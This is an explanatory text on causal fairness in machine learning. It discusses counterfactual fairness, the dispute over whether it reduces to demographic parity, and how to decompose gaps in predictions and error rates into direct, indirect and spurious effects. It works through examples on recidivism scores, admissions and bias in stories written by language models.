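Changing a student's race in the fitted model shifted the predictions of both the full and the unaware predictor. Changing sex hardly shifted them, because sex had only a weak effect on grades and exam scores in the model. The test assumed that the causal model was true, so it measures how much accuracy is lost by requiring fairness under that model and cannot show that the model describes law students correctly.

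Ordinary regression sometimes produces a fair predictor by itself. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that knows each driver's race and whether the car is red. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. In a linear model, a regression on car colour alone leads to higher premiums for that group. A regression on both colour and race gives race a weight that cancels the group's preference for red, so the prediction depends only on aggressiveness. The cancellation fails if race itself affects the outcome, because the regression then uses race to predict that effect too.

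### What a violation leaves open

Setting a defendant's race to another value changes the direct path and every indirect path at once. Counterfactual fairness therefore forbids direct and indirect effects together, and a violation does not show which of them is responsible. Compare the first tool above with one that ignores convictions and adds a point for being Black:

```
score = 2.5 + x + z
```

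This tool also gives the defendant 4.5, and would give him 3.5 if he were white. The test result is the same, although the effect is entirely indirect in the first tool and entirely direct in this one. An auditor who wants to know the source still has to separate the paths.

Spurious effects do not violate counterfactual fairness. Suppose a classifier flags each defendant with probability 0.1 + 0.2z, where z is 1 if the defendant is young and 0 otherwise, and 40 percent of racial group x0 and 60 percent of group x1 are young. Race does not cause age, so changing a defendant's race would not change their prediction, and the classifier is counterfactually fair. It still flags 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 18 percent of group x0 and 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 22 percent of group x1, a gap of 4 points. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* proves that closing every causal path from the attribute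 to the prediction makes the direct and indirect effects zero, which leaves only the spurious effect.

Whether such a gap is acceptable depends on what causes it. Counterfactual fairness allows a predictor to use a cause of the protected attribute, such as the race of a defendant's mother. Kusner and colleagues comment that anyone troubled by this should add the mother's race to the list of protected attributes. Some readers took that advice as part of the definition. Silva (2024), one of the four researchers who proposed the criterion, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that it never was, and that which attributes deserve protection is a value judgement.

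A court may also accept some of the causal paths, and path-specific counterfactual fairness exempts those paths. If the court accepts the path through convictions, the analyst leaves the defendant's five convictions in place at the third step, his score stays at 4.5, and the first tool passes. When every mediator is exempt, only the direct path remains and the criterion becomes the flip test.

### Effects that cancel

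The corrected tool is counterfactually fair because two effects of race cancel. Being Black raises the score by a point through convictions and lowers it by a point directly. Plečko and Bareinboim regard such cancellation as a weakness of the criterion. In their example, women perform one unit better at work than men, and pay depends on performance plus a one-unit bonus for men. Pay is counterfactually fair even though the employer discriminates directly against women.

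Silva answers that the criterion was meant for designing predictions, whereas pay in this example is an existing outcome. A designer who chooses to predict from the part of performance that sex does not affect will get a formula that contains sex. Both points are sound, because the corrected risk score and the unfair pay use the same arithmetic. If race raises convictions through biased policing, subtracting two convictions corrects the record. If women really do better work, the bonus for men takes away what those women earned. Telling a correction from discrimination requires judging the separate paths, and the decomposition is more informative for this than a test of counterfactual fairness.

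Effects can also cancel between people. Suppose a tool flags Black defendants under 30 and white defendants aged 30 or over, and half of the defendants of each race are under 30. The tool flags 50 percent of each racial group. The average effect of race is zero, and so are the direct, indirect and spurious effects in the explanation formula, yet every defendant would get the opposite prediction if his race were different. Kusner and colleagues use this kind of case to explain why they don't settle for a rule about averages, such as P(ŷ | do(x1)) = P(ŷ | do(x0)). Counterfactual fairness detects the problem because it compares predictions for each record.

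Plečko and Bareinboim question whether counterfactual fairness is truly individual, since people with the same record can have different background factors and the definition requires only that the probabilities match. This objection matters only for classifiers with some randomness of their own, and Silva considers those cases "essentially useless". If a classifier always gives the same output for the same inputs, the actual prediction is certain, so every possible counterfactual prediction has to equal it.

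### The dispute over demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the causal apparatus adds almost nothing to the much simpler requirement of equal prediction rates. Their argument that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity has four premises:

1. Nothing in the model causes the background factors. This is part of their definition.
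2. Nothing in the model causes the protected attribute. Rosenblatt and Witter say that this is true of every causal model they know of in this literature.
3. The background factors are therefore independent of the protected attribute.
4. Once the attribute is set to a given value, the prediction depends only on the background factors.

The conclusion follows in a chain of equalities:

```
P(ŷ | x1) = P(ŷ(x1) | x1) = P(ŷ(x0) | x1) = P(ŷ(x0) | x0) = P(ŷ | x0)
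```

The first and last equalities hold because setting a person's race to its actual value changes nothing. The second is counterfactual fairness, averaged over everyone in group x1. The third follows from premise 3. That premise means both groups would have the same rate of high scores if everyone were white, so it amounts to assuming no spurious effect.

The classifier that uses only age breaks the third equality. If everyone were white, it would still flag 22 percent of group x1 and 18 percent of group x0, because the groups differ in age. Premise 2 rules this case out, since in the graph for the risk score an unobserved factor affects both race and age. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) gives the precise condition. All counterfactually fair predictors satisfy demographic parity if and only if "ignorability under selection"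 holds, meaning that, among the people in the data, the protected attribute is unrelated to the values that the other variables would take under each setting of the attribute.

This half of the dispute therefore depends on whether the protected attribute shares a cause with anything else the predictor uses. The way people enter the data can create the same problem. Suppose race and age are unrelated in a county, but police are especially quick to arrest young Black residents. Black defendants in the court's file will then be younger on average than white defendants, and a counterfactually fair tool that uses age will flag them more often. Silva agrees that the implication holds in the simplest graph, where race and a background factor separately influence the record and the predictor uses only the background factor. It fails once the graph includes confounders or exempt paths.

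The converse claim is that any predictor with demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial change. Rosenblatt and Witter declare the predictor's output to be the background factor u and define a new predictor that returns u. Demographic parity makes u independent of race, and the new predictor's output does not change when race changes, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

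Silva objects that naming a number u does not make it a cause of the record it was computed from. Silva's example is a predictor that scores people by how many standard deviations they are above or below their own group's average. Applied to an exam, it gives both groups the same distribution of scores, so demographic parity holds. If an applicant is one standard deviation above her group's average, the score she would have had in the other group depends on ρ, the correlation between people's actual and counterfactual marks. With normal distributions, her counterfactual score has a mean of ρ and a variance of 1 − ρ². If ρ = 1, she would keep her rank, and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If ρ = 0.5, her counterfactual score would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so the predictor is not counterfactually fair. ρ cannot be estimated from data, because nobody takes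 the exam as a member of both groups.

Silva is right about the converse. The tool that flags young Black and older white defendants satisfies demographic parity but treats everyone differently because of race. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a university can meet demographic parity by admitting only those women who faced few barriers. Rosenblatt and Witter concede that a predictor with demographic parity may violate counterfactual fairness when the causal model is given in advance. Their theorem applies when the analyst may choose the model. But an auditor looking for the source of a disparity needs a model of how the records came about, not one chosen to make the predictor pass. Even honest analysts may choose different models. In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez (2026) points out that the same criterion can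 be met or violated to different degrees under different causal models.

The paper is more convincing as a warning about practice. Fawkes and colleagues show that if an analyst wrongly assumes ignorability and fits a model to the data, the resulting "counterfactually fair" predictor satisfies demographic parity on those data but has no causal guarantee. Their example is law school applicants with a disability that halves the time they can study. Those who apply in spite of it are probably exceptional, but a model fitted to applicants will treat them as average people who happen to have a disability. Silva replies that a sound model would assume that the disability lowers marks, and would therefore rank an applicant with the disability at least as high as one without it who has the same marks. That is correct if the analyst builds in the assumption. If the model is only fitted to the applicants'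 data, it may show little difference in marks between the two groups, which would leave nothing to correct.

Rosenblatt and Witter also report experiments in which two simple methods for equalising the groups' predictions beat Kusner and colleagues' three methods on fairness, accuracy and speed. The comparison is partly unfair because Kusner and colleagues' first method should use only variables unaffected by race and sex, but Rosenblatt and Witter used every variable except race and sex, including the exam scores.

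### The cost to other goals

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, raise a different objection: decisions that satisfy causal criteria are typically worse by everyone's standards than some alternative. Their example is a college with a limited number of places. Each person with a say in admissions values an applicant by the chance of graduating, plus a bonus λ for applicants from an underrepresented group:

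```
u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × [1 if in the underrepresented group]
```

People differ over the size of λ, which can be zero. A policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if the college could adopt another one, with no more places, that all of them prefer. The theorem says that for almost every population, every policy that satisfies path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness, is strongly Pareto dominated. The same holds for two criteria that compare applicants by how they would do if admitted or rejected. The main conditions are:

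- The decision makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group. They may disagree only about the balance between groups.
- Applicants' values are spread continuously, without large clusters at exactly the same value.
- For the path-based criteria, at least two of the categories within which the criterion compares people contain members of every group.

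"Almost every" excludes populations in which the numbers match exactly by chance. The reasoning is that a policy that nobody can improve on must admit the applicants above some cut-off in each group. With two groups and a fixed number of places, choosing one cut-off determines the other. The fairness criterion then imposes several equations, and the same pair of cut-offs could satisfy them all only by coincidence.

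Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants in a world where race affects educational opportunities, and opportunities affect both preparation and test scores. The college saw only race and test score. The best policy that satisfied counterfactual fairness was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance of admission. Other policies produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

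A second theorem explains the lottery. For the kind of applicant with the highest chance of admission, counterfactual fairness requires that chance to equal the average chance over all the records such an applicant might have had in the other group. No chance in that average can be higher than the maximum, so all of them must equal it. If every applicant could have had any of those records, then by the same argument everyone must have the same chance. If the college also considers a variable that race does not affect, such as age, it could admit by age but still not by test score.

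The lottery result depends on the counterfactual record being uncertain. If race shifts everyone's test score by the same number of points, a college can set cut-offs for each race that differ by that number and be counterfactually fair. The corrected risk score and the Fair Add predictor for law students both work this way. In the risk score's model, race adds exactly two convictions to every record. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention this exception but doubt that race often has such a uniform effect. The lottery result also does not cover criteria like Nabi and Shpitser's that compare averages over broader categories of people, although the theorem about dominated policies usually covers them.

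Silva's paper replies to this type of complaint without naming the theorem. It describes counterfactual fairness as a filter on the information that a prediction may use. Anyone who expects the filter to settle how to allocate places, or to guarantee Pareto optimality, has, in its words, "seriously misunderstood it". A college could predict first-year marks with a counterfactually fair model and then make offers by a separate rule, such as one that sets a minimum intake of students from poor families. This reply limits what the theorem can be used against, but it gives up the idea that the final decisions should be counterfactually fair.

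The theorem also covers only goals that depend on which applicants the college admits. Its claim about "everyone" therefore excludes people who think it wrong in itself for race to influence an admission. The theorem proves that a better policy exists but not how much better it is, although in the simulation the lottery did far worse than the alternatives.

Silva adds that the chance of graduating is not a neutral measure if students from some groups still face discrimination after they arrive. A college could change that chance, for instance by letting struggling students transfer quickly to a programme that suits them better. Similarly, a government could share a bank's losses on loans to business owners whose customers are prejudiced. Nilforoshan and colleagues prefer to drop the fairness constraint and choose the policy with the best expected results, counting diversity among the goals.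 Their approach still requires causal knowledge, because the college has to estimate how each applicant would do if admitted.

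## What the classifier adds to differences in its data

A risk score can violate counterfactual fairness simply by predicting accurately in a county where race affects who gets arrested. The violation then reflects the county as much as the tool. To find out what the tool contributes, an analyst has to compare its predictions with actual outcomes. One method breaks down the group gaps in outcomes and in predictions into causal effects, then compares the two sets of effects. Another breaks down the gap in error rates between groups, using only people with the same outcome.

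### Comparing the gaps effect by effect

The explanation formula can split a gap in outcomes as well as a gap in predictions. Take the county from the worked example with age and convictions, and suppose new arrests follow the same formula as high scores, but without the race term:

```
P(Y = 1) = 0.1         + 0.2z + 0.4w
P(Ŷ = 1) = 0.1 + 0.05x + 0.2z + 0.4w
```

| Percentage points | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap |
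|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrests (Y) | 0 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 12.8 |
| High scores (Ŷ) | 5.0 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 17.8 |
| Added by the tool | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

The tool inherits 12.8 points from the county and adds 5, all of them along the direct path.

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* turns this comparison into a standard. As in path-specific fairness, the group should have no effect on the prediction through paths that a court rejects. The paper adds that the group's effect on the prediction through accepted paths should equal its effect on the outcome through those paths. The standard leads to demographic parity if the court rejects every path and to predictive parity if it accepts them all. Predictive parity requires people with the same prediction to have the same outcome rate in both groups: P(y | x1, ŷ) = P(y | x0, ŷ). Except in degenerate cases, no predictor can satisfy both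 criteria unless the outcome is unrelated to the group. The paper treats them as the ends of a range, and the court's choice of acceptable paths determines where in that range a predictor should fall.

Missing mediators distort the comparison less than they distort a direct effect on its own. If schooling is missing from the records and influences arrests and scores equally, it inflates both direct effects by the same amount, so the difference between them does not change. An excess direct effect therefore points to the classifier, though not necessarily to its use of race. The tool may rely on a questionnaire answer that race influences but that does not help predict arrests.

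### What a cut-off adds

A classifier can widen a gap even when its scores are accurate. In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) imagine a company that used to hire 49 percent of the women and 51 percent of the men who applied. An accurate model gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51. If the company now hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women, and the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

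They call the difference between the final prediction and the score the margin complement:

```
M = Ŷ − S,   where Ŷ = 1 if S ≥ t and 0 otherwise
```

Here S is the score and t the cut-off. Since Ŷ = S + M, each causal effect on the prediction is the effect on the score plus the effect on M. Plečko and Bareinboim also prove that under the standard fairness model, the effects on the best possible score, P(y | x, z, w), equal the effects on the outcome. With this score, the effects on M are exactly what the cut-off adds to the effects on the outcome.

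Suppose 50 percent of white defendants and 70 percent of Black defendants have prior convictions, both groups have the same age distribution, and the risk of a new arrest is 0.1 + 0.05x + 0.5w. A tool that uses these exact risks and flags everyone at 0.5 or above will flag all defendants with prior convictions and nobody else.

| Percentage points | Direct | Indirect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrests | 5 | 10 | 15 |
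| Added by the cut-off | −5 | 10 | 5 |
| Flagged as high risk | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The total gap grows by only 5 points, but the cut-off removes the direct effect and doubles the indirect one. *Mind the Gap* has a similar example about applicants with and without a doctorate, although its formulas fit a qualification measured on a continuous scale, for which the cut-off enlarges both effects. A court that accepts the path through convictions would still have to decide whether to allow a cut-off to double that path's effect. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that regulators need to give instructions on this.

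### Unfair predictions from fair labels

*Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) examines when training for accuracy itself creates unfairness. It defines "introduced total variation" as the size of the gap between groups in predictions minus its size in the labels (the outcomes in the training data). The paper proves that training rewards widening the gap in at least one model with a given causal graph if and only if the graph contains an input that is both useful for prediction and associated with the protected attribute. Most realistic graphs meet this condition.

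The way training penalises errors also matters. If a developer penalises the squared error, the best prediction is the expected outcome, which avoids the jump that a cut-off causes. Ashurst and colleagues show that a gap can appear even then. In their example, a music school uses the result of an earlier test to predict who will pass a final exam. Half of each sex has high aptitude. Regardless of sex, 95 percent of high-aptitude students and 5 percent of the others pass the final exam, so the labels are fair. The earlier test is biased, because all high-aptitude men pass it but only 90 percent of high-aptitude women do. Among the other students, 5 percent of each sex pass it.

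| Earlier test | Prediction without sex as an input | With sex: women | With sex: men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 0.095 | 0.136 | 0.050 |
| Passed | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.907 |

(The paper gives 0.01 for men who failed, but its other figures imply 0.05.) Without sex as an input, the average prediction is 0.48 for women and 0.52 for men, although half of each group will pass. A student may have failed the test because of low aptitude or because of the bias against women, and the model cannot separate these causes without the student's sex. It gives all students who failed the same low prediction, which is too low for the women and too high for the men.

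Adding sex as an input removes the gap. The reason is general and takes three steps:

```
average of Ŷ in group a = average of P(Y = 1 | inputs) in group a
                        = average of P(Y = 1 | inputs, a) in group a
                        = P(Y = 1 | a)
```

The second step holds if the protected attribute is one of the inputs, or if it adds no information beyond them. The average prediction for each group then equals the group's actual rate. This is an argument against deleting the protected attribute when the labels are fair, but if they are unfair, it follows from the same equations that the model reproduces the gap between groups in those labels.

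The remedy also slightly lowers the prediction for women who pass the earlier test, from 0.905 to 0.903, because some of them are less able than their result suggests and the model now relies on the rates for women alone. If the school admits everyone with a prediction above 0.5, the gap returns, because it will admit exactly those who passed the biased test, 47.5 percent of women and 52.5 percent of men. Ashurst and colleagues note that admitting each student with a probability equal to the prediction would avoid this, but few applicants would want their admission decided by chance.

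To see how often accurate training introduces a gap, they generated random six-variable models whose graphs allowed it. The gap grew by more than 1 percentage point in 20 percent of the models when training counted wrong predictions, and in 16 percent when the best prediction was the expected outcome. Because the models were random, these rates are little evidence of how common the problem is in courts or banks.

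### When an effect moves to another path

The total gap can shrink while the classifier adds a new effect. In another example from Ashurst and colleagues, reviewers of job applications give 5 points for a degree in either mathematics or statistics, then add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80 percent of the mathematicians and 20 percent of the statisticians. A model whose only input is the degree learns to give mathematicians 5.6 points and statisticians 4.4.

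The gap between men and women falls from 2 points to 0.72, so the introduced total variation is negative. But the effect of sex through the choice of degree rises from zero to 0.72. An auditor who considers degrees a fair criterion would approve the path through them, and so would clear a model that penalises statisticians because many of them are women. Grabowicz and colleagues call this mechanism induced discrimination. An auditor can detect it by comparing the effects on Ŷ and Y along each path.

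The same thing can happen when a developer deliberately blocks an unfair path. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* shows this with simulated data in which the outcome falls by 1 for each unit of the protected attribute X and rises by 1 for each unit of either of two permitted inputs correlated with X. When the researchers trained a neural network with a strong penalty on the direct effect of X, its weights on the permitted inputs fell from about 1 to about 0.5 because the network used them to recover part of X's influence.

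To fix this, they add a second penalty that keeps the influence of the permitted inputs close to what it was before. They prove that a predictor can fully meet both goals only if the permitted input's effect on the outcome does not depend on the protected attribute. If a prior conviction raises the risk of arrest more for Black defendants than for white ones, a model that ignores race cannot give convictions a weight that is right for both groups.

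The researchers also trained models to predict reoffending from the Broward County records. They prohibited direct effects of race, sex and age, but allowed effects through prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. The model with a strong second penalty kept the influence of the permitted inputs much closer to the original than the other constrained models did. Its accuracy was similar to theirs, but it kept slightly more of the prohibited direct effects.

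### Generative models

An ordinary classifier replaces one step of a real-world process, the one that produces the outcome, and takes people's ages, races and convictions as given. A language model that writes about people also has to supply their education and income, and perhaps their age and race, so it can distort any step of the process.

*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* extends the comparison to such models. The estimation formula for each intermediate rate has three factors, one each for the outcome, the mediators and the confounders. The study allows each factor to come either from a survey of real people or from the language model, and replaces them one at a time:

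1. The model receives a real person's race, age, sex, education and income, and supplies only the outcome.
2. The model receives race, age and sex, and supplies education, income and the outcome.
3. The model supplies everything.

The analyst recalculates the direct, indirect and spurious effects at each stage. The change in each effect from one stage to the next measures the effect of the new replacement. For an ordinary classifier, only the first replacement can change these effects.

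The study tested ten open-weight language models on a sample of 8,192 people from each of three American surveys. The models wrote short stories about the people, and another language model extracted the values. The outcomes were monthly marijuana use, diabetes and an income below $50,000. Measuring three effects at three stages in three surveys gave 27 effects per model to compare with the real ones. Depending on the model, 15 to 44 percent of these effects were larger than the real ones, 7 to 44 percent had the opposite sign, and the rest were too small.

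Two cases show how far a model can depart from the survey. Positive numbers mean a higher rate among Black and Hispanic people than among white people.

| Percentage points | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana use, survey | −3.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| Marijuana use, Gemma 3 27B (stage 2) | 4.3 | −0.4 | 6.7 | 10.6 |
| Diabetes, survey | 5.7 | 2.7 | −5.2 | 3.2 |
| Diabetes, Qwen 3.5 27B (stage 3) | −1.8 | −6.3 | −1.6 | −9.7 |

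Gemma's stories reverse the direct effect on marijuana use, in line with a stereotype. Qwen's stories also reverse a real pattern, but in the other direction, by making diabetes more common among white people. A developer who tried to correct both models by lowering the rates for minorities would make Qwen's error worse.

Models from the same developer were no more alike in their errors than models from different developers. The average distance between same-developer models was 0.80, compared with 0.76 expected by chance. With only ten models, the test could easily have missed a real similarity.

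The results concern stories, and a model might give more accurate figures if asked directly for the rate of diabetes. The share of an error attributed to each replacement can also depend on the order of the replacements. The study left out closed commercial models because of cost, so it does not cover the strongest systems.

### Splitting the gap in error rates

Ashurst and colleagues connect introduced gaps with equalized odds, the requirement of equal error rates. If a classifier with two possible predictions satisfies it, then

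```
gap in Ŷ = gap in Y × (true positive rate − false positive rate)
```

The bracket's absolute value is at most 1, so when error rates are equal, the gap in predictions cannot exceed the gap in outcomes. In ProPublica's tables, the gap in scores is twice the gap in arrests, which implies that error rates are unequal. However, unequal error rates do not show which path is responsible. Zhang and Bareinboim point out that American anti-discrimination law requires a plaintiff to show a causal connection between the practice and the disparity.

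Their 2018 paper on equality of opportunity therefore splits the error-rate gap itself. For the risk score, let y stand for no new arrest and ŷ for a high score. The gap in false positive rates is P(ŷ | x1, y) − P(ŷ | x0, y), and it has three counterfactual components:

```
ERd = P(ŷ(x1, W(x0)) | x0, y) − P(ŷ(x0) | x0, y)
ERi = P(ŷ(x1, W(x0)) | x0, y) − P(ŷ(x1) | x0, y)
ERs = P(ŷ(x1) | x0, y) − P(ŷ(x1) | x1, y)

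gap = ERd − ERi − ERs
```

These are the direct, indirect and spurious effects again, restricted to people who were not arrested, and the same proof applies. The definitions are simpler than in the general case because the outcome affects none of the tool's inputs. If it did, the analyst would also have to hold the outcome fixed in each scenario.

### Why conditioning on the outcome links its causes

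Restricting the analysis to one outcome can create associations that do not exist in the population. Suppose half of the defendants of each race are young, so race and age are unrelated, and the probability of a new arrest is 0.2 + 0.3x + 0.3z, where x is 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white defendants, and z is 1 for young defendants and 0 for older ones. Then 80 percent of older white defendants and 50 percent of young white defendants avoid arrest, compared with 50 percent of older Black defendants and 20 percent of young Black defendants. The young therefore make up 38 percent (0.5/1.3) of the white defendants without a new arrest, but 29 percent (0.2/0.7) of the Black ones.

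Race and age both influence arrest, so they are correlated among people who avoided it. Black defendants in this county face a higher risk of arrest, and those who avoid it tend to be older than white defendants who do. If a tool flags young defendants, it flags half of each racial group, but its false positive rate is 10 points higher for white defendants. This gap is a spurious component that would be zero if the analyst had not separated people by outcome.

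The same problem makes some of the components hard to estimate. To calculate ERi, the analyst needs to know what convictions a white man who avoided arrest would have had if he were Black. Avoiding arrest is evidence about his record and temperament, but the data do not show how that evidence would apply if he were Black. Zhang and Bareinboim's criterion for estimation requires recorded variables that block every non-causal link from race and the outcome to the tool's inputs. Convictions do not meet this criterion because they influence the outcome directly, and no third variable can block a direct effect.

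If the developer removes convictions from the inputs, age and sex are enough to meet the criterion, and the direct component becomes

```
ERd = Σ [ P(ŷ | x1, z) − P(ŷ | x0, z) ] × P(z | x0, y)
      z
```

The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, and it seems stricter than it needs to be for the direct component. A white defendant's convictions "as a white man" are the convictions on his record. Anyone who can run the classifier could therefore estimate the direct component by keeping convictions as an input, changing the race entry for each white defendant who was not arrested, and averaging the changes in the prediction. Estimating the indirect and spurious components does require the missing information.

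### Two experiments with error rates

Zhang and Bareinboim first tested their method on synthetic data. Because they knew the full causal model, they could calculate every component for every classifier. They trained one classifier without constraints, one with half the gap in false positive rates, and one with each component halved. In the table, a positive number means that the component raises the false positive rate of group x1 relative to x0.

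| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap | Direct | Indirect and spurious together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90.4% | −0.476 | 0.381 | −0.857 |
| Gap halved | 90.4% | −0.238 | 0.620 | −0.858 |
| Each component halved | 90.1% | −0.238 | 0.191 | −0.430 |

Halving the gap left the sum of the indirect and spurious components almost unchanged. The whole improvement came from more direct discrimination against group x1, which offset the other two. Halving each component produced the same gap with less than a third of that direct effect, and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

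A further simulation in Zhang and Bareinboim's technical report shows that a limit on counterfactual fairness can hide the same kind of offsetting. One classifier kept the combined causal effect within 0.06, but in its true positive rates the direct component was −0.102 and the indirect component was 0.096.

In the second experiment, Zhang and Bareinboim trained new classifiers on the Broward County records to predict reoffending. With race, age, sex and convictions as inputs, the unconstrained classifier was 74.6 percent accurate and had a gap of −0.077 in false positive rates. Constraining the gap narrowed it to −0.005 and lowered accuracy to 73.7 percent. They did not calculate the direct component of either classifier, because the inputs failed their criterion.

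They then dropped convictions from the inputs. The direct component was −0.066 without a constraint and 0.015 when they constrained the error gap. Limiting the direct component itself brought it to −0.001, with an accuracy of 72.1 percent. The 2.5-point drop from 74.6 percent doesn't measure the effect of removing direct discrimination alone, because this classifier also lacks convictions, a strong predictor of arrest.

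The recidivism results are much milder than the synthetic ones. The synthetic experiment proves that constraining the error gap can make direct discrimination worse, but in the Broward County data the constraint reduced the size of the direct component from 0.066 to 0.015. The negative signs are also surprising because, with the groups labelled as in the definitions, they mean that the unconstrained classifiers treated Black defendants more leniently, the reverse of what ProPublica found for COMPAS.

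### Bias, variance and noise

Unequal error rates can also have a statistical explanation that involves no causal paths. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts:

- Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available inputs.
- Bias is the error a type of model makes because it is too simple to match the best predictor. It has nothing to do with prejudice.
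- Variance is the error that comes from training on one limited sample instead of another.

The difference in error between groups 0 and 1 is then

```
| (N0 − N1) + (B0 − B1) + (V0 − V1) |
```

and each part has its own remedy. A developer can reduce variance by collecting more training data, bias by choosing a more flexible model, and noise only by measuring new variables. If the noise differs between groups, no model can equalise the errors without either new information or a deliberate increase in someone's bias or variance. Chen and colleagues think such an increase is hard to justify in a hospital, where it would mean worse predictions for some patients.

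They tested the approach on census income data with a model that wrongly predicted a low income for 45 percent of high-earning women and 39 percent of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people narrowed the difference in this error by 40 percent, and they estimated that with unlimited data it would settle at about 4 percentage points. The difference in false positives was already about 8 points and would stay there, so more data of the same kind would not reduce it. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41 percent of high-earning women but only 16 percent of high-earning men, which suggests that more detailed job categories might help.

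In a second test, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. For cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12 to 30 percent across ethnic groups. In a third test, they predicted ratings from book reviews, with a mean squared error of 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. They estimated that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented sex could eliminate this difference.

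The music school example shows how the causal and statistical accounts fit together. With sex as an input, the best predictor gives women and men the same average prediction, but its mean squared error is 0.103 for women and 0.067 for men, because the earlier test is less informative about women's aptitude. This difference is due to noise, so a better test would reduce it, but more students or a more flexible model would not. The causal graph explains why the test is less informative for women.

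Chen and colleagues take the recorded outcomes as correct and set aside historical bias in them. By their measure, a model that predicted every arrest perfectly would not discriminate, even if the arrests reflected biased policing.

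## When the causal graph is uncertain

Splitting a disparity into causal effects requires a causal graph, which the analyst has so far assumed. Data can rule out some graphs but usually leave several that fit equally well and imply different sources of the disparity. Researchers respond in three ways: they learn as much of the graph as possible from the data, test how far a hidden factor could change the answer, or report a range instead of a single number.

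### Two graphs for the same data

Suppose the protected attribute X is religion and a tool flags people by neighbourhood alone. Half of a county's residents belong to each religious group. In group 1, 80 percent live in the north of the county, compared with 20 percent of group 0. The tool flags 60 percent of people in the north and 10 percent of people elsewhere. It therefore flags 50 percent of group 1 and 20 percent of group 0, a disparity of 30 points. With N for neighbourhood, two graphs could explain this:

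```
X → N → Ŷ     religion affects where people live
X ← N → Ŷ     where people live affects their religion
```

The first graph is right if landlords elsewhere turn away members of group 1. The second is right if people who grow up in the north tend to adopt the local religion. The two graphs describe the joint distribution in different ways, but the results are equal:

```
P(x) × P(n | x) × P(ŷ | n)  =  P(n) × P(x | n) × P(ŷ | n)
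```

The first two factors on each side multiply to the joint probability of x and n, so each graph can produce any data the other can. Yet under the first graph all 30 points are an indirect effect of religion and the tool violates counterfactual fairness, while under the second they are all spurious and the tool satisfies it. A larger sample would not show which graph is right, but records of whether people converted before or after they moved might.

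*Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2023) compares a similar pair of graphs that also have a direct arrow from the attribute to the outcome. If the third variable is a mediator, the total effect of the attribute equals the disparity. If it is a confounder, the analyst has to adjust for it, and the indirect effect is zero.

The direct effect in the explanation formula is safer because its estimate doesn't depend on which variables the analyst calls confounders and which mediators. The estimation formula weights each combination of these variables by P(w | x0, z) × P(z | x0), which equals P(z, w | x0), the frequency of that combination in group x0. Relabelling a variable only moves points between the indirect and spurious effects, provided that no hidden factor interferes.

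### Learning the graph from data

Causal discovery algorithms look for patterns that only some graphs can produce. In the example, religion and flagging are unrelated among people who live in the same neighbourhood, as both graphs imply. A graph in which the arrows meet at N implies instead that religion and flagging are unrelated in the county as a whole but may be related within a neighbourhood, so an algorithm can reject it.

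Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. Chikahara explains in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) that a single diagram can represent the whole class, with arrows where all the graphs agree on an edge's direction and plain lines where they differ. In the example, the diagram is X — N — Ŷ.

Chikahara's method makes three assumptions common in this field: that the graph has no cycles, that no hidden factor affects two of the recorded variables, and that the data are faithful, meaning that every independence comes from a missing connection and not from effects that cancel out. The second assumption is doubtful for most social data. The third can fail if a developer has trained a classifier until its disparity vanished.

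Binkytė and colleagues tested several algorithms on simulated data from a known graph with six variables and seven arrows. PC and FCI test for independences, while GES searches for the graph that best balances fit and simplicity. All three found the right connections, but from 100,000 records they could determine the direction of only four of the seven arrows, and more data would not have helped. Another algorithm, LiNGAM, can determine the direction of every arrow if the relationships are linear and the noise does not follow a normal distribution. It recovered the whole graph when the noise was uniform but made mistakes when the noise was normal.

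They then applied PC, FCI, GES and a method designed for studying discrimination to race, sex, age, prior convictions and reoffending in the Broward County data. PC and FCI found a direct arrow from race to reoffending, while the other two did not. Where an algorithm left a line undirected, Binkytė and colleagues tried each permitted direction and recalculated the effects of race on reoffending:

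| Percentage points | Highest estimate | Lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of race | 12.5, if race affects age and sex | 5.0, if age and sex are confounders |
| Effect through age or sex | 9.6, if race affects both | −6.4, if race affects sex but age affects race |

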